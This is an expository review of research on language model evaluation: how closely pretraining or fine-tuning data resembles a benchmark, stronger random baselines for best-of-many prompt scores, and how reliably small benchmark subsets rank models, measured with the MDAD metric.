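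They also chose text to match one benchmark at a time. The model trained on text resembling TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, scored 48.8% on it and 50.4% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. The model trained on text resembling HellaSwag scored 15.6% on TriviaQA and 61.5% on HellaSwag. A general improvement in text quality couldn't produce that pattern. But models trained on text chosen for all ten benchmarks did worse on 39 others than models trained on text chosen by a standard filter.

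These results are consistent with the 2023 paper because the two studies made different comparisons. Mizrahi and colleagues changed the text but kept the benchmark fixed, so differences in task difficulty could not affect their results. Yauney and his coauthors compared tasks of unequal difficulty using the same text. More text like TriviaQA makes a model better at TriviaQA, but the model may still find it harder than HellaSwag.

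Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, found the same thing with a measure very similar to the one that came closest to working in 2023. They used the cross-entropy between word frequencies in a benchmark and in a pretraining collection, which equals the KL-divergence plus a constant for each benchmark. They pretrained models of three sizes on up to four collections. On each of ten benchmarks, models scored higher when pretrained on the collection whose word frequencies were closer to the benchmark's.

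Collections also differ in quality, so Kim and colleagues then selected documents from within a single collection. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the fifth of an educational web collection that best matched seven benchmarks averaged 61.9% on them, compared with 59.1% for one trained on random documents. The gain on four other benchmarks was under a point, within the variation between training runs. The measure did not rank the collections correctly on tests of grammar, arithmetic and non-English text. Kim and colleagues did not study whether the effect persists after the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

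### Which resemblance matters

Embedding similarity has a mixed record outside pretraining. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape...*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) finetuned more than 1,000 models on ten datasets. A dataset's perplexity under the original model was a better predictor of the model's improvement than the dataset's embedding similarity to the benchmark.

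Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, distinguished training text that looks like a test question from text that has the same solution. They finetuned a model on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories. Its accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Finetuning on the text with the closest embeddings, but without equivalent problems, left accuracy at 65% to 69%. This was a somewhat weak test of embedding similarity, because even the closest text had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. Finetuning on rewritten versions of logic-grid puzzles barely helped and sometimes hurt.

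Some researchers are therefore trying to build better measures of similarity. *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining* (2025) argues for judging embeddings by how well they reflect what happens during pretraining, for example whether texts with similar embeddings are equally hard for a model to predict. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) compares the neurons that a document and a task activate in a model, instead of using text embeddings.

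## Telling a real difference in scores from chance, 2024 to 2026

The experiments on training data all relied on benchmark scores, and many of the differences they found were only a point or two. From 2024 on, Yauney studied the scores themselves, mostly on small tests, which researchers use because good questions are expensive to write and large models are expensive to run. He worked with Mimno on how to tell whether a model beats guessing, and at USC on how to tell whether one model beats another.

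### The luckiest of many prompts

In-context learning is a way to give a language model a new task without training it further. The user writes a prompt with a few solved examples and a new question, and the model continues the pattern. For example, a prompt for sorting film reviews might contain four reviews marked positive or negative, followed by an unmarked fifth.

The scores depend heavily on details that shouldn't matter, such as which examples are in the prompt, their order and the formatting. Researchers therefore often try many prompts on the same questions and report the best score. That score is partly luck, because each new prompt gives even a model that is only guessing another chance to score well. Researchers still tend to compare the best score with the usual random baseline, which is the score a single guesser would get on average.

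Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, proposed comparing the best of $t$ prompts with the best of $t$ random guessers. Suppose a test has $n$ questions and a guesser has probability $p$ of getting each one right. The chance of exactly $k$ right answers is $\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$, and adding up these chances from 0 to $k$ gives $F(k)$, the chance of $k$ or fewer. The best of $t$ guessers gets $k$ or fewer only if all of them do, which has probability $F(k)^t$ because they guess independently. Subtracting the chance of $k-1$ or fewer leaves the chance that the best score is exactly $k$. The stronger baseline is the average of this best score, as a fraction of $n$:

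$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n} k\left(F(k)^t - F(k-1)^t\right)$$

Two guessers each answer two true-or-false questions at random. Each gets none right with probability 1/4, one with probability 1/2 and both with probability 1/4. The better score is 0 with probability 1/16 and at most 1 with probability 9/16, so it is exactly 1 with probability 8/16 and 2 with probability 7/16. Its average is 1.375 out of 2, or 69%.

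For 100 two-choice questions, the baseline is the usual 50% with one prompt, 57.5% with ten, and about 64% with 200. The increase is much smaller on a large test. With 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 prompts to raise the baseline to 57.5%.

The baseline is an average, so a model can beat it by luck. The best of ten guessers gets at least 58 of 100 two-choice questions right about half the time. Yauney and Mimno also give the probability that the best of $t$ guessers would do at least as well as a model with $k$ right answers, which is $1 - F(k-1)^t$. For 60 right answers out of 100, this probability is about 3% for one guesser and 25% for the best of ten. Reporting it is more informative than giving the baseline alone and requires no extra data.

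The 2021 comparison with shuffled labels needed hundreds or thousands of random draws, but here the formula gives the distribution of random scores exactly.

### How many results still beat chance

Yauney and Mimno tested six models with about 7 billion parameters: Llama 2, OLMo, Falcon and a counterpart of each trained to follow instructions. They compressed the models to make the setting harder. They used 16 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Lite, each cut to at most 200 questions. For every model and task, they ran separate experiments with one, two and four solved examples per prompt, trying up to 200 prompts in each, for a total of 288 experiments.

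The best prompt beat the usual baseline in 255 experiments and the stronger one in 199, so 56 (22%) of the results that had seemed better than chance no longer did. Five tasks accounted for 51 of the 56, including identifying languages, spotting logical fallacies and guessing a film from emoji. On eight tasks the two baselines always led to the same conclusion, even though one of those tasks had only 32 questions.

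Yauney and Mimno chose weak models and hard tasks, so the 22% figure is not an estimate for published research. They also checked two published studies. Moran Mizrahi and colleagues had tried ten wordings of each instruction, and 3.3% of their above-chance results on BIG-bench Hard and 6.0% on BIG-bench Lite fell below the stronger baseline. Melanie Sclar and colleagues had tried 320 prompt formats with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and five of their 51 above-chance results (9.8%) fell below that baseline.

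The stronger baseline can also be too strict because it assumes independent guessers. One model may give similar answers under many prompts, so 200 prompts may give it far fewer than 200 separate chances to be lucky. Yauney and Mimno say this dependence makes it difficult to build a formal test. Luck could therefore explain a score below the baseline, but such a score doesn't show that the model was guessing.

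When researchers choose a prompt on one set of questions and then test it once on fresh ones, the usual baseline is correct for the fresh questions. But a test set becomes less useful each time someone uses it, so it helps to know beforehand whether a prompt is worth testing. Yauney and Mimno split each task at random 100 times, chose the best prompt on three quarters of the questions and predicted whether it would beat chance on the rest.

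The usual baseline gave the right prediction 82% of the time and the stronger one 79%, although the paper's abstract calls the stronger one the better predictor. The prompts beat chance on the fresh questions 73% of the time, so a method that overpredicts success will still often be right. When the prompts that beat chance are given the same total weight as those that didn't, the stronger baseline scored 0.80 and the usual one 0.67, where guessing would score 0.5. The stronger baseline's advantage was fewer false alarms, so it is the better choice for someone about to announce that a model has a new ability.

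Readers can apply the correction only if they know how many prompts a team tried. In a random sample of 20 papers on in-context learning from EMNLP 2023, a major language processing conference, Yauney and Mimno found three that reported the best score over several prompts. Only one of the three reported how many times its authors had used the test questions. A similar problem exists across the field because many teams use the same benchmarks, even if each team uses them only once.

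### Choosing ten questions out of thousands

One of the DILL Lab's research questions is whether test sets can reliably show which of two models is better. Yauney studied this question in his main paper there, written with Warraich and Swayamdipta.

That paper is about micro-benchmarks, small subsets of a benchmark that developers use instead of the full set to save time and money. Earlier work had suggested that as few as ten questions could be enough. Yauney and colleagues tested whether such subsets rank models in the same order as the full benchmark, and whether carefully chosen questions do better than random ones. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, selected the paper for an oral session in April 2026. Benchmarks were the conference's largest category that year, with 71 papers (airesponsibly, 2026, *Major Theme at ICLR 2026*).

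The two best-known selection methods, Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks, start with source models that have already answered every question in the benchmark. Anchor Points groups questions on which the source models' confidence rises and falls together. It then takes one question from the middle of each group and weights it by the group's size. If the same models tend to get the same 300 algebra questions wrong, one of those questions can represent all 300. tinyBenchmarks uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates each question's properties from the pattern of right and wrong answers. It then groups similar questions and picks one near the centre of each group.

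Researchers had judged these methods in two ways. Mean estimation error is the average distance between a model's score on the subset and its score on the full benchmark. Kendall's tau measures how well the subset preserves the order of a whole set of models:

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{2 \times \text{number of pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

Neither estimation error nor tau is quite what a developer choosing between two models needs. If a subset overestimates both models' scores by 5 points, the estimation error is 5 but the order is still correct. A tau of 0.74 means that 87% of pairs are in the right order, but it doesn't show which ones, and they may mostly be pairs whose order was obvious without a test.

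Yauney and colleagues instead sorted pairs of models by the gap between them on the full benchmark. Let $M_1$ be the better model of a pair on the full benchmark, and let $\Delta_{\text{full}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{micro}}$ be its lead over $M_2$ on the full benchmark and on the micro-benchmark. For pairs whose gap falls in a narrow range $B$, usually half a point wide, agreement is the share that the micro-benchmark ranks correctly:

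$$\text{agreement}(B) = \Pr\left(\Delta_{\text{micro}} > 0 \mid \Delta_{\text{full}} \in B\right)$$

The Minimum Detectable Ability Difference, or MDAD, is the smallest gap at which agreement reaches 80%:

$$\text{MDAD} = \min\left\{\text{centre}(B) : \text{agreement}(B) \ge 0.8\right\}$$

An MDAD of 6 means that the micro-benchmark ranks two models correctly at least 80% of the time if they are 6 points apart, but less reliably if they are closer. The 80% threshold is a convention from statistics. When the team tried thresholds from 70% to 95%, the MDADs rose with the threshold, but how the methods compared with each other changed little.

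MDAD usually agrees with the older measures, but it can distinguish cases that they don't. It can also be similar where an older measure differs. With ten questions, Anchor Points had a tau of 0.73 on BIG-bench Hard and only 0.43 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but its MDAD was about 6 on both.

### When random questions are good enough

The team used MMLU, MMLU-Pro, BIG-bench Hard and GPQA, which range from 448 to about 12,000 questions. They took models' existing answers from public leaderboards, covering 366 models for MMLU and up to 470 for the others. In each of 50 trials, they split the benchmark's questions in half at random. They normally used 300 models to select questions from one half, then checked whether those questions ranked another 50 models the same way the whole half did.

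With ten questions from BIG-bench Hard, tinyBenchmarks had an MDAD of 16 and Anchor Points had one of 6. The tinyBenchmarks figure fell to 4 with 100 questions and 1 with 1,000. With ten questions from MMLU, tinyBenchmarks had an MDAD of 12.5, compared with 20 for random sampling. Choosing questions carefully helps at this size, but most of these tests can only separate models that are far apart. When two models were 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro, no ten-question test ranked them correctly more than 65% of the time.

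The exact values are uncertain. For the best ten-question test on BIG-bench Hard, the abstract gives a limit of 4 points and the results section gives 6. For Anchor Points with ten questions from MMLU-Pro, the paper gives 3.5 and the poster by Yauney and colleagues gives 5. Estimates for larger subsets of MMLU-Pro still had a margin of error of about a point after 50 trials.

The advantage of careful selection shrinks as the subset grows. With 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, the MDAD was 6.6 for random sampling and 4.1 for Anchor Points, and with 100 it was 4.4 and 3.7. At about 250 questions, random sampling was competitive with the other methods on the three larger benchmarks, and every method had an MDAD of 2 or less. For GPQA this happened at 200 questions, but those were nearly all of the half that the team selected from, so the result means little.

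Anchor Points was the best method for very small subsets and the worst for subsets of 1,000 questions. The team suspect that its groups, each represented by one selected question, become too uneven in size. When it divided MMLU-Pro into 1,000 groups, 47% of them contained a single question, while the largest 10% of groups contained half of all the questions.

Random sampling also doesn't require running hundreds of models on the full benchmark first, and it took about 3 seconds per trial on MMLU-Pro, compared with 165 for tinyBenchmarks. Adding more source models improved the other methods less than adding a few more questions did.

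### Models of the same size

Small subsets do worst at comparing similar models, which developers often need to do. The team looked at 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters each. Most scored between 27 and 40 on the full MMLU-Pro. With 10 or 25 questions, every method had an MDAD of at least 5, and 51% of the pairs of models were no more than 5 points apart. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods had an MDAD of 2, and 21% of the pairs were within 2 points.

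Yauney and colleagues describe those 51% of comparisons as unlikely to be preserved. That is too strong, because a difference below the MDAD means only that the micro-benchmark ranks the two models correctly less than 80% of the time. It might still rank two models 4 points apart correctly 70% of the time, which would be a poor basis for choosing between them but better than chance.

The same analysis explains why small subsets often identify the best model, as earlier researchers had noticed. The top model tends to be well ahead of most others. Among the 32 models, two thirds of the top model's comparisons were above an MDAD of 5, compared with only a third for a model in the middle. A developer may need only a few questions to tell whether a new model is among the best, but many more to tell whether it has moved from fifteenth to twelfth.

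Small subsets are also adequate for comparing models of very different sizes. In a version of the experiment with 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, about a third of the comparisons between models of roughly 7 billion parameters were too close to rank reliably, as were about a third of those between models of roughly 70 billion. Only 6.9% of the comparisons between a small model and a large one were too close.

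### The case for small subsets

Yauney and colleagues recommend that people using micro-benchmarks first decide how small a difference matters, then choose a subset of questions large enough to detect it. They consider ten well-chosen questions enough for a rough idea of a model's performance, and suggest several hundred random ones for finer comparisons.

Other researchers continue to develop ways of shrinking benchmarks. Wang et al. (2026) report in *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* that 50 of HellaSwag's 10,000 questions, chosen by their method EssenceBench, preserve 95% of model rankings within a 5% shift. This is compatible with the USC results, because small subsets have trouble with models that rank close together, and such models can swap places without exceeding the allowed shift. A direct comparison would require calculating the MDAD of EssenceBench's subsets.

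A limitation of the USC study probably favours the selection methods. The team divided models at random into those used to choose questions and those used to test the choice, so both groups contained similar models. In practice, developers choose questions using existing models and then test newer, usually better ones. Questions that separated the old models may be too easy to separate the new ones. In a parallel study that Yauney and colleagues discuss, Guanhua Zhang, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt tried to predict the scores of strong models from those of weaker ones. Random sampling, with or without a statistical correction, had lower errors than the other methods.

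The USC team checked whether micro-benchmarks were too closely fitted to the particular questions in a benchmark. On the half of the questions the team had set aside, MDADs rose by at most half a point for the three larger benchmarks. They rose by about a point for most methods when the team chose questions separately for each subject.

The experiments also covered only tasks with a fixed set of answers. The team say that MDAD would extend easily to other kinds of scores, including those for open-ended writing, but they did not test this. No model in the study scored above 59% on MMLU-Pro, well below the scores of today's leading models.

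### Whether the questions fit the purpose

A micro-benchmark that matches the full benchmark perfectly can still be useless to someone whose task the benchmark doesn't cover. Diddee, Yauney (the second author), and colleagues built BenchBrowser to help people find test questions that fit their task. A user describes the task in ordinary words, and a language model writes a few sample questions for it. The tool then searches about 70,000 real questions from more than 20 benchmark collections for the closest matches and removes those that are clearly off topic.

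An automatic judge rated 89% of the top 20 results at least partly relevant for broad subjects such as law, but only 56% for specific uses such as winter gardening tips. The researchers attribute part of this gap to a shortage of suitable questions. Changing a search from programming in Python to programming in Go sharply reduced the number of matches, so a high score for "programming" may mostly reflect skill in Python.

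Tests of the same subject can also rank models differently. Some of the best models on BIG-bench's multiple-choice questions about Hinduism were nearly the worst on HellaSwag questions about Hinduism, where a model picks the best continuation of a passage. The models may handle one format better than the other, or the two sets may cover different parts of the subject. Chance could also contribute, since the BIG-bench task has only 175 questions, too few to rank closely matched models reliably.
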